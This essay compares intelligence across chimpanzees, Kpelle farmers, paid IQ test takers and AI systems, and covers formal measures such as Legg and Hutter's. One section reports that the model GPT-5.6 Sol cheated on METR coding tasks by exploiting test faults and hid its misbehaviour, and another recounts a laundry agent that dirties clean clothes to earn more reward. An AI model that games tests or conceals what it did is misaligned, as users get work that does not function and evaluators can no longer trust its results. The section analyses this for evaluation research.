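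Ayumu may still be ahead of people on longer sequences. Roberts and Quillinan turned the test into an online game, in which about 170 people completed some 16,500 trials. With five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds or less, 66 players came within 5% of Ayumu's accuracy. Their version was easier, because the numerals always ran in sequence from 1, so a player who had lost track of one could sometimes work out which it was. Half the players also did 24 trials or fewer, so luck may have helped some of them. But with nine numerals at 210 milliseconds, people succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, about 3%, and the best player got 18% right. Matsuzawa has reported chimpanzees getting 80% right with eight numerals at that speed.

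Most of these players had far less training than Ayumu, which was also the problem with the first study. Practice clearly helped them. In Roberts and Quillinan's statistical model, every extra 1,000 trials went with a rise of about 11 percentage points in the share of numerals correct. To find out whether chimpanzees really do better with eight or nine numerals, researchers would have to train people for as long as Matsuzawa's group trained Ayumu.

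Matsuzawa has suggested that humans lost this sort of snapshot memory as they gained language, because the meanings we attach to symbols interfere with it. Roberts and Quillinan tested this by replacing the numerals with colours, arrows and arbitrary shapes. If meanings interfered, people should have done better with these symbols, but they got about 10% fewer right. The test isn't decisive, since numerals are also more familiar.

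Ayumu presumably wanted apple from the test and the students presumably wanted something else, but they shared a task goal, touching the squares in order. None of Ayumu's critics thought the difference in motive made the comparison meaningless. They thought the students needed practice. A fair comparison depended on giving both sides an equal chance to learn the task.

### A tree instead of a ladder

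Even a perfect test of memory for numerals would not show where chimpanzees belong in a ranking of all animals. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists assumed such a ranking existed. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell (1969) attacked the assumption in *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology*. The scala naturae, or ladder of nature, is the ancient idea that living things form a single series from the simplest creatures up to humans. A psychologist who held this idea might test a fish, a pigeon, a rat, a cat and a monkey, and treat the results as stages in the evolution of intelligence.

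Hodos and Campbell objected that evolution has produced a branching tree. Rats were not the ancestors of cats, nor cats of monkeys. The goldfish's ancestors have been evolving for as long as ours since the two lines separated, so a modern goldfish isn't a surviving early stage of any other animal. A steady rise in scores from fish to monkey is therefore no evidence of how intelligence developed over time. To study that, researchers have to choose species whose family relationships bear on the question. They can also compare distant relatives to study a different question, how a way of life shapes an ability.

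The argument is right about descent, but it doesn't rule out every ranking. Cheetahs and swordfish are on different branches of the evolutionary tree, and we can still compare their top speeds. Someone who thinks a monkey is smarter than a goldfish can't say it is higher on the evolutionary ladder, because there is no ladder, but may still be able to point to what the two animals can do. That leaves the question of what a test of the two would have to show.

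### What a failed test can mean

In *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (1987), the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in degree or in kind. He meant this as a null hypothesis, a claim to hold until the evidence rules it out, and he argued that decades of experiments on fish, reptiles, birds and mammals had not ruled it out. He excluded humans because they have language.

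Macphail's main reason was that an animal can fail a test without being stupid. Suppose a goldfish never learns which of two panels will give it food. It may be unable to tell the panels apart, may not be hungry, or may find a panel awkward to push. Macphail called such factors contextual variables. Until experimenters rule out these problems of perception, motivation and movement, the failure isn't evidence of lower intelligence.

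Perception could matter even in Ayumu's case. Roberts and Quillinan cite work showing that chimpanzees fixate more often and more briefly than people do, so a chimpanzee might take in more of the screen. However, when nine numerals appeared, their human players picked the first one correctly about 80% of the time. This suggests that people could see the numerals well enough but quickly forgot where they had been.

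Differences in how animals move can make their test scores hard to compare. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews an experiment with a peanut in a fixed tube too narrow for a hand. The solution is to add water until the peanut floats to the top. Children could pour the water from a pitcher, but chimpanzees had to fill their mouths at a dispenser and spit into the tube repeatedly. When the tube already held some water, 5 of 21 chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 2 of 12 four-year-old children and 6 of 12 six-year-olds. When it was dry, all 23 chimpanzees and all 12 four-year-olds failed, but 4 of 12 six-year-olds succeeded. The older children may well have understood the problem better, but pouring and spitting are such different actions that the scores alone can't show whether they did.

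Motivation is harder still. *Primate Memory*, a chimpanzee researcher's article in Inference, reports that infant chimpanzees at Bossou, in Guinea, steal nut kernels from their mothers, sometimes seven in quick succession. As they get older they steal less and try harder to crack nuts with stones, though stealing would be easier. The researcher concludes that they don't crack nuts only for the food. If so, an experimenter who offers food as a reward may be wrong about why an animal takes part.

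Read and colleagues draw a much bolder conclusion from nut-cracking than Macphail would have allowed. About a quarter of the chimpanzees at Bossou never learn it, even though they watch others do it every day. The task requires an anvil, a nut and a hammer. Chimpanzees that fail either put the nut on the anvil and hit it with a fist, or put it on the ground and hit it with a stone. Read and colleagues infer that these animals can hold only two items in working memory at once. In Taï National Park in Ivory Coast, chimpanzees use exposed tree roots as anvils, and all of them learn. Read and colleagues think this is because a root that is always there doesn't take up any working memory. From this and other evidence, they put the working memory of chimpanzees at 2 ± 1 items, compared with the traditional figure of 7 ± 2 for human adults.

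The explanation is ingenious, but the evidence from nut-cracking is weak. In another experiment that Read and colleagues mention, 13 zoo chimpanzees had everything they needed to crack nuts, but none learned how. The experimenters suggested that chimpanzees must reach a certain stage of development before they can crack nuts. Read and colleagues object that these animals were already older adults, past the age at which chimpanzees can learn the skill. Memory is therefore only one of several possible causes of failure.

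A test closer to ordinary foraging also gave a higher estimate. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a study in which 13 zoo chimpanzees searched boxes for food and had to remember which ones they had already tried. The animals differed a lot, but some remembered at least their last four choices, which is above the range of 2 ± 1.

Chimpanzees did much worse than people in a computer version of the card game in which players turn over cards to find matching pairs. In *A Species Difference in Visuospatial Working Memory*, Washburn, Gulledge and colleagues (2007) gave the game to humans and other primates, who used a joystick to move a cursor over the cards. Read and colleagues report that the chimpanzees did slightly better than chance with two or three pairs of dot patterns and no better than chance with four, while people's advantage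 over chance grew with the number of pairs. Washburn and colleagues suggest that language may help people connect what they saw with where they saw it. That would fit Macphail's exception for humans, and would mean that the game measures more than memory capacity.

### Can anything disprove Macphail's hypothesis?

Critics complained that Macphail had made his hypothesis almost impossible to disprove, because somebody can always suggest another explanation after an experimenter rules one out. M. E. Bitterman, who compared learning in fish, turtles, birds and mammals, had already proposed a partial remedy, which he called control by systematic variation. An experimenter can't make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, but can test both at several levels of hunger. If the rat does better at every level, hunger is unlikely to explain the difference. The method works only for factors the experimenter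 has thought of, and practice turned out to be an important factor in Ayumu's case.

Another reply is to look at where an animal succeeds as well as where it fails. Deborah Olson and colleagues (1995) tested the memory of four seed-storing species of the crow family, including Clark's nutcrackers, which depend heavily on their stores in winter. The nutcrackers did best of the four at remembering locations but had no such lead at remembering colours. If they had been hungrier, or better at pecking the apparatus, they should have led on both tests. The most likely explanation is that they have an unusually good memory for places.

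If that is right, species do differ in how well they perform particular mental tasks. Macphail could still say that a specialised memory isn't general intelligence, and the result doesn't show that nutcrackers are smarter than jays overall. But his hypothesis is weaker as a positive claim. Nobody has proved a difference in general intelligence between a pigeon and a monkey, but that doesn't show they are equal, especially if the tests so far have been too crude to find one.

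### Testing many abilities at once

Researchers now often give the same animals a battery of tests, so that a single awkward task matters less. Read and colleagues summarise two large batteries. In the first, Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) compared 105 children aged about two and a half with 106 mostly adult chimpanzees, and also tested orangutans. The children did much better than the chimpanzees on social tasks but no better on tasks about the physical world. The social tasks were less fair to the chimpanzees, because the experimenters were human and only the children were dealing with their own species.

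Victoria Wobber and colleagues (2014) studied how these abilities develop by giving 14 tasks to 48 children and 49 chimpanzees between two and four years old. The children did better on the social tasks at every age. On the physical tasks, the two groups did about equally well at age two, but only the children improved after that. The groups did not differ at any age on the tasks that measured attention and motivational control. This makes it less likely that the chimpanzees did worse on the other tasks just because they were distracted or impatient.

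A set of tests designed for one species may also need changes before another can take it. Simone Pika and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Physical and Social Cognitive Skills*, adapted Herrmann's tests for eight hand-raised ravens, which have beaks instead of hands. By four months old, the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on many of the physical and social tasks, though they had more trouble with the spatial ones. Their position on the evolutionary tree gave no reason to expect this. But adapting a test can make it easier or harder, so similar scores don't prove equal ability.

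Careful comparison can therefore establish that one species is better than another at something specific, such as remembering locations or learning from what others do, even if they live very differently. Sometimes it can also rank them across several abilities. In Wobber's battery, the four-year-old children did at least as well as the chimpanzees in all three areas and better in two, so they came out ahead on that battery however we weight the areas. But Read and colleagues report that chimpanzees did better than bonobos at understanding physical causes, while bonobos did better at understanding social ones. To call either species smarter overall, we would have to decide how to weigh social understanding against physical understanding, and we can't decide that from the test results.

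Even the children's lead depends on which tasks the battery contains. A four-year-old would probably lose to Ayumu on a task that flashed eight numerals on a screen for a fifth of a second.

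## Kpelle farmers and GPT-5.6 Sol: test takers who do not share the tester's aim

A chimpanzee may fail a test it could have passed because it isn't hungry, and experimenters can't ask it what it was trying to do. They can ask human test takers, but they have to think of the right question.

### How a fool would sort

The Kpelle are a people of Liberia, many of them rice farmers. In the 1960s, the psychologists Michael Cole and Joseph Glick belonged to a group that studied how Kpelle people with little or no schooling remembered, classified and reasoned. In one task, a farmer was shown a heap of familiar objects and asked to group the ones that belonged together. The researchers expected foods in one pile, tools in another and so on. Farmers instead put a knife with an orange, because the knife cuts the orange, and said that a wise man would do it this way. When an exasperated experimenter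 finally asked how a fool would do it, they sorted the objects by type, as he had hoped they would.

Writers usually trace this story to a 1975 review chapter by Glick. It is a fieldwork anecdote rather than an experimental result. The familiar versions omit how many farmers heard the question about the fool and how many then changed their piles, so we can't tell how common the response was.

The research around the story is better documented. In *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking*, Cole, Gay and colleagues (1971) describe their "tribal adults" as rice farmers aged 18 to 50 who couldn't read and spoke at most a few words of market English. They admit relying partly on their assistants' judgement to decide who belonged to the group. In *Culture and Thought*, Cole and Scribner (1974) add that before the memory experiments the researchers used anthropologists' methods to check that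 people knew the items and how their language grouped them. So even without the story about the fool, we have good reason to believe that a Kpelle farmer knew a potato was food and a hoe was a tool.

The story suggests why someone might know these categories and not use them. An instruction to put together the things that belong together doesn't specify how they should belong together. The tester was thinking of categories, but the farmers were thinking of use, so they were answering a different question. If the tester gave a point for every object placed in its category, a farmer would get a low score for a sensible answer.

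A tester could reply that the task was meant to show which grouping comes to mind first. In that case the low score is accurate, but it measures a habit or a preference. It isn't evidence that the farmer can't sort by category, and he did sort that way in the second round, if it happened as Glick told it.

The second round also bears on step 1 of the argument, which says that a comparison requires a shared purpose. The farmers now shared a task goal with the tester, but they hadn't accepted his view of how a sensible person sorts things, and they thought they were imitating a fool. People can work toward someone else's definition of success without accepting it, as long as they know what it is.

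Correct answers can mislead a tester too. Cole and Scribner describe Kpelle children who had to learn which cards an experimenter counted as correct, such as all the red ones. The younger children may have memorised four particular cards: one red circle, one red square, two red circles and two red squares. A child who did this could eventually get every card right, just like a child who had noticed the colour, but would have learned nothing that helped with the next problem. *What is cultural about crosscultural*, a review by Cole's laboratory from the late 1970s, quotes the complaint that group tests reveal the product of thinking but not the process.

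By this time, psychologists who compared cultures no longer thought they could take an experiment abroad "like a piece of luggage", according to Scribner (1976) in *Situating the experiment in cross-cultural research*. She quotes Glick's view that they should test people in comparable ways, which need not be identical. Ayumu's contest with the university students was unfair even though they had identical screens.

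### Paying people to try harder

The farmers were presumably trying to do the task well as they understood it. Someone can also understand a test and not care about the result. Researchers can measure how much this affects IQ scores by paying some people for better scores and comparing them with unpaid people.

For more than a decade, the best-known estimate of how much rewards raise intelligence test scores came from *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011). It combined randomised experiments on 46 samples, with 2,008 people in all. Rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or 9.6 IQ points (one standard deviation is 15 points). Samples with below-average scores gained about 14 points, and the others gained about 4. If this was right, many low scores reflected indifference as well as ability.

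The result did not hold up. One of the studies in the analysis, published in 1978 by the child psychologist Stephen Breuning and a co-author, had found that rewards such as record albums, portable radios and tickets to sporting events raised IQ scores. Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) reports that the journal has retracted the study because of concerns about its data, and that a federal investigation found in 1987 that Breuning had fabricated results in other work.

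The psychologist Russell Warne had asked for that retraction. In *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* (2025), he says that Breuning's study supplied almost a quarter of the data in the 2011 analysis. Without it, the average gain falls to 0.47 standard deviations, or about 7 points. The remaining studies also show strong signs of publication bias, meaning that studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Correcting for this reduces the gain to 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 points, and the true gain could be zero. Duckworth and her co-authors retracted their paper in May 2025. Warne works for a company that sells an IQ test, so he has an interest in the answer, but he takes these figures from their retraction notice.

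The retracted paper also contained a second study, which Breuning's data did not affect. Observers watched 15 minutes of video of each of 251 boys taking an IQ test and rated how hard he was trying. The boys who seemed to try harder had higher scores and did better later in life. Measured IQ explained 5.0% of the differences in adult employment, but intelligence explained only 1.6% once Duckworth and colleagues allowed for motivation. For academic performance the drop was proportionally smaller, from 40.1% to 31.0%. This suggests that test scores partly reflect a general willingness to do what is asked, which is useful at work. But a boy who is stuck on a question can easily look like a boy who isn't trying, so the ratings may have picked up some ability.

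Newer experiments fit the smaller estimate better. In 2022, Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reported three experiments in which more than 1,200 adults took tests online, some for a bonus. The bonus raised scores by about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 points. Larger bonuses did not raise scores more than smaller ones, and the gain was not statistically significant in any of the three experiments alone. Warne considers this the best evidence available. *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort* reports a smaller experiment in which 99 adults took a set of tests both with and without payment. They reported more effort when paid, but their scores did not rise significantly.

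These experiments mainly measure the effect of money on scores, and effort may matter more than money. If a small bonus makes people try only slightly harder, their scores will hardly change even if effort is important. Bates (2025), in *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, tried to separate the two. He asked people before a test how hard they would try, because people who have just done well may conclude that they must have tried hard. A preliminary study of 393 adults supported this suspicion. Their scores had a correlation of 0.24 with the effort they reported afterwards, but only 0.03 with the effort they had promised beforehand.

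Bates then gave 500 adults a ten-question test about folded paper. He offered a random half of them £2 if they got at least one more question right on a second version. He later repeated the experiment with 1,237 people. The offer increased intended effort both times, but Bates found no significant effect of effort on scores and concluded that any effect is negligible or absent.

This is too strong. In the larger experiment, Bates estimated the effect of effort at 0.27, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.62, so the data are compatible with no effect or a considerable one. *Effort Matters*, a commentary on his study, estimates that he would have needed about 6,500 people for a good chance of detecting a moderate effect. It also pools his data with the 2022 experiments and finds a significant effect of very uncertain size. Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026), in *Gender, confidence,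 and the mismeasure of intelligence, competitiveness, and literacy*, found that measured intelligence depends on financial incentives, particularly for women, and on whether the measure accounts for how confident people are in their answers.

Most comparisons between two people would keep the same order even if a reward raised one person's score by 2.4 points. If we picked pairs at random and rewarded one person in each, the order would change only when that person had been behind by less than 2.4 points. With the usual bell-shaped spread of IQ scores, this would happen in about 4 or 5 pairs in 100. With a gain of 9.6 points, the original estimate, it would happen in 17 or 18. The comparisons that changed would mostly be too close to trust anyway.

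Unequal effort can more easily distort comparisons between groups. A difference of only two or three points between the average scores of two large groups can be reliable, and unequal effort could account for all of it. We also learn little from the experiments about people who refuse to cooperate. Warne grants that a bored person who answers at random to get the test over with will do very badly.

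### Playing for fun and playing for points

Paying people for a better score helps because most people want money. A tester who compares a person with an AI system can't count on any reward that both want. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, thinks this causes serious trouble for the popular definition of intelligence as the ability to maximise reward. He accepts that we can compare two stock traders by their profits after a day's trading, or two AI agents by how much of the same reward they earn, but he sees a dilemma in comparing a person with an AI agent.

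Suppose a person and an AI agent both play a puzzle game. Comparing their points, an external reward, is unfair because the designers probably built the agent to aim only for a high score, while the person may give up some points to enjoy the game more. Internal rewards, such as the person's enjoyment, are hard to compare because there is no good way to measure how much the person received or to convert it into the agent's kind of reward.

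One solution Chen considers is to assume that everyone is trying to earn the points. He thinks this makes the comparison fair but reduces intelligence to skill at solving an optimisation problem. The definition then no longer explains why, for example, it seems smarter to wait for two marshmallows than to eat one now.

The first half of the dilemma is a problem for a tester who only watches people play. Suppose a woman who likes making patterns with the tiles finishes with 8,000 points, while a program gets 10,000. We can't infer much from her score about how many points she could have got. But the tester can ask her to play for points, much as the experimenter in Liberia asked for the fool's arrangement. If she then gets 12,000, she has beaten the program at scoring points, even if she found the game dull. If she gets 9,000, boredom may still be lowering her score, though the IQ experiments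 suggest that it usually makes only a modest difference among adults who have agreed to take part.

The second half of the dilemma matters only if intelligence is an amount of satisfaction. If one man beats another at chess all evening, we can call him the better player without comparing how much each man enjoyed the games, even if the loser enjoyed them more.

Chen's worry about the marshmallows can also be answered by counting the rewards at the end instead of after each move. He objects that we then can't tell whether a player who waited foresaw the larger reward or was just lucky. That is true of one game, but luck is an unlikely explanation if the player keeps getting the larger reward over fifty games.

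Assuming that everyone pursues the points is therefore less of a problem than Chen thinks. However, a test taker can earn points without doing what the points are supposed to measure. In one of Chen's own examples, an AI agent trained to do laundry earns a reward for cleaning dirty clothes, and starts to dirty clean clothes so that it can wash them again. It would score very well in a contest that counted garments washed, but people would not want it to do their laundry.

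### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A similar problem arose in June 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is how long the task would take a person, not how long the model runs. The test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

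Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR (2026) published three estimates of Sol's time horizon, which differ only in how METR treated the attempts in which Sol cheated.

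| Treatment of the attempts that involved cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

At 40 hours a week, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work, so the middle estimate provides very little information. The highest estimate is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

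The same attempts can give such different results because the success rate depends on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. It solves three, fails four and cheats on the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if cheating counts as success, and 43% (3 out of 7) if the tester drops the three cheating attempts. So the model's time horizon is more than ten hours if cheating counts as success and less than ten hours under the other two rules.

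The best scoring rule depends on what the tester wants to know. METR normally counts cheating as failure, and someone who needs working software would agree, because a program that passes its tests without doing its job is no use to them. A security team testing whether a model can get around its restrictions might count the same attempt as a success, even if it agreed with METR about everything the model did.

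Under either rule, we still don't know whether Sol could have solved those tasks honestly. Dropping the attempts gives a fair estimate only if Sol was as likely to cheat on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheated mostly when it was stuck, dropping those attempts removes failures and makes it look better than it is. Dropping them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

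METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so Sol, like the Kpelle farmers, might have scored differently with clearer instructions. But the farmers had received a vague instruction and openly did what they thought sensible. METR reports that Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour as well as to cheat, which makes simple misunderstanding a less likely explanation. We can say this without deciding whether a language model has purposes of its own, because METR needed a rule only for what counts as completing a task.

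The rule also affects how Sol ranks against other models. Transformer notes that a time horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, two Anthropic models. At 270 hours Sol would be far ahead of both, but that comparison would be fair only if METR also counted any cheating by the Claude models as success. According to step 4 of the argument, a benchmark result shows only which system did better at the benchmark's tasks, and here even that depends on what the evaluator counts as doing a task.

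METR judged from other evidence that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It used benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it also says the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

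## Two formal measures that do without a shared purpose

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on a particular list of coding tasks. Some theorists have tried to define intelligence generally enough that no such list is needed. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter add up the reward an agent would earn in every environment that a computer could simulate. Eliezer Yudkowsky measures how high the outcome an agent achieves ranks in its own order of preference. Both definitions give a number to any agent, whatever its purposes. If either is a good measure of intelligence, one system can be smarter than another even when their own purposes differ.

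### Reward in every environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one. They proposed that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

To make this exact, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In their example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

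The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
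- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to earn in μ, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on some chosen general-purpose computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of μ in the total. Each extra bit of program halves it.

The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, which few people would consider the more intelligent answer. An agent that expects simple patterns will sometimes do worse because of it, but it does well on average under these weights.

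The measure puts some familiar systems in a sensible order. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it only plays chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation scores higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would score, but they think it might not be very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

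Unlike Lawrence, they ignore the resources an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. An earlier, related test, the C-Test, uses a computable substitute for K. People have taken the C-Test, which includes letter sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m).

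Legg and Hutter still give every agent a goal, which is to maximise reward, and they say that "in a sense its goal is fixed". They compare this with training an animal, which may only ever want treats but has to learn whatever trick earns them. The agent's own purposes don't enter the formula, so a person who would rather enjoy a game than win it, as in Chen's dilemma about rewards, gets a lower score. The measure requires a task goal in each environment, and whoever sets the rewards supplies it.

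### A coin game and a maze

Something must also determine the weights. Suppose there are only two environments, a coin game with K = 1 and a maze with K = 3. The coin game then has a weight of 2<sup>−1</sup> = 0.5, and the maze 2<sup>−3</sup> = 0.125. Agent A is poor at the coin game and perfect in the maze, while agent B is fairly good at the coin game and nearly hopeless in the maze.

| Agent | Reward in the coin game | Reward in the maze | Score if K is 1 for the coin game and 3 for the maze | Score if K is 3 for the coin game and 1 for the maze |
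|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.225 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3125 | 0.125 |

With the original values, A scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 1.0 = 0.225 and B scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.3125, so B is more intelligent. Swapping the two values of K puts A ahead by 0.525 to 0.125, although neither agent has changed. A smaller change, setting K to 1 for the coin game and 2 for the maze, also puts A ahead, by 0.35 to 0.325.

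K can change in this way because the length of a program depends on the language. In a programming language with a built-in command for drawing mazes, the maze has a very short description. Mathematicians usually don't worry about this, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translation program. Changing the reference machine therefore changes K by at most the length of the translator, no matter how long the object being described is. A hundred extra bits hardly matter for a file of a billion bits. But in Legg and Hutter's formula K is an exponent, so a ten-bit difference can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

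Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could reverse the ranking of two agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple.

### Afraid of hell

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how bad the problem could get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, an ideal agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given the weights of its reference machine. No real computer could run AIXI, but by definition it gets the highest possible score when the measure uses the same machine.

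Leike and Hutter chose a reference machine that gives a lot of weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular rule, but once the agent breaks the rule, it gives no reward ever again, which they call going to hell. An AIXI that starts with these weights follows the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, so it never learns that hell doesn't exist. If the rule is to predict a string of 0s and 1s with a method that gets only every third digit right, AIXI will get a third of the digits right, while random guessing would get half.

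This AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on a measure that uses an ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter also kept AIXI unchanged and chose a machine for the measure that gives it a score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. They found that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, ranks almost at the top under some choice of weights. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

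Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to identify them in 2010 by looking at how short a program each machine needs to imitate the others, but the calculation has no stable answer. We could allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard, and some rigged machines would still qualify. For example, a machine can be rigged so that the threat of hell keeps AIXI obedient whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, and that machine needs at most ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that no theorem can limit the effect of the choice of machine on AIXI as one does for K.

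These results concern the worst case. They don't show that two reasonable choices of machine would lead to different verdicts on Deep Blue, and Legg and Hutter report that the order of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. Here too, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel advise, a comparison is fairly safe if nearly every plausible weighting gives the same result.

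One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so dominance compares agents without weighting the environments. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Their proof finds a situation in which two agents would act differently and constructs an environment that rewards one of those actions forever and gives nothing for the other. Even a sensible agent therefore fails to dominate a foolish one, because some computable environment rewards the foolish action. One agent can dominate another only on a narrower set of environments, and someone has to choose that set.

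Oldenburg and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's formula as an example of realism, because weighting different environments assumes that they can all be combined into one total. Pluralists reply that even an abstract target contains assumptions about what is useful and which limits matter. Leike and Hutter's proofs support that reply, though Oldenburg and colleagues cite Hutter as a realist. But the proofs only make the comparison relative to a set of weights, which works like Chang's standard of comparison. Once the weights are fixed, the formula applies to two agents that have nothing else in common.

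Simplicity also may not be a good basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

### No free lunch

Legg and Hutter can't weight every problem equally, though that might seem the most even-handed choice, because they have infinitely many environments and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Equal weights are possible when the number of problems is finite, but then every agent gets the same score.

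Suppose the sky is either blue or green on each of three days. Anna predicts that the third day will be like the second, and Ben predicts that it will be different. Anna is right in four of the eight possible colour sequences and Ben in the other four, so if all eight are equally likely, neither is the better forecaster. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that on this assumption, even a thousand years of blue skies would leave green just as likely as blue tomorrow.

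In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved general versions of this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorems. All learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen when their performance is averaged equally over all possible problems, and the same is true of all methods of searching for the best solution. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) applies this to how scientists often choose among prediction methods. They test each method on data it wasn't fitted to and keep the one with the fewest errors. Keeping the one with the most errors would do just as well, on average over all problems.

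In *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines*, Holm and Banerjee (2024) follow the AI researcher François Chollet in concluding that there is no truly universal intelligence. They say we have to decide which tasks we care about before comparing the intelligence of different systems. A test based on what dogs care about, for example, would presumably include more tasks involving smell. Holm and Banerjee argue that we think we are more intelligent than other animals because we define intelligence by the tasks we care about.

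This is close to step 1 of the argument, but the theorems support it less than they seem to. Almost all the problems in the average have no pattern, and doing well on them is like predicting coin flips. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for a tie when search problems are weighted equally. All methods tie if and only if shuffling the values of any problem in the set among its solutions always produces another problem in the set. Only a negligible fraction of possible sets meet this condition, and Igel and Toussaint think the sets that matter in practice are unlikely to be among them.

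Legg and Hutter answer the theorems by pointing out that their measure doesn't weight all problems equally. Lattimore and Hutter support this by proving that some method does better than chance when simpler problems have more weight. They call this result "extremely weak", but they also describe a method that does well on structured problems if it gets good training data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) likewise concludes that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning when the data are simple.

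Wolpert objects that this kind of work assumes a particular distribution of problems and then finds, unsurprisingly, that some methods suit it better. Unequal weights don't automatically favour any given method, and if we average over all possible ways of weighting the problems, every method ties again. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) also questions this second average, since an equal weighting of weightings needs as much justification as an equal weighting of problems. It suggests that a more basic reply is to ask why we should assume any such distribution.

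Wolpert treats equal weighting as a mathematical tool, not a description of the world. The theorems therefore give us no reason to think Anna and Ben are equally good forecasters in our world, where a blue sky one day is usually followed by a blue sky the next. But Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the theorems' conclusion only because they chose weights that favour patterns. That choice is sensible for anyone who lives in a world with patterns, and it doesn't depend on what Anna and Ben want from the forecast.

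### Opening a safe and parking a car

Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed a measure in 2008 that takes each agent's preferences as they are. We list the possible outcomes, put them in the agent's order of preference, and find the outcome it actually got. Its optimisation power, in bits, is

−log<sub>2</sub> (number of outcomes the agent ranks at least as high as the one it got ÷ number of possible outcomes)

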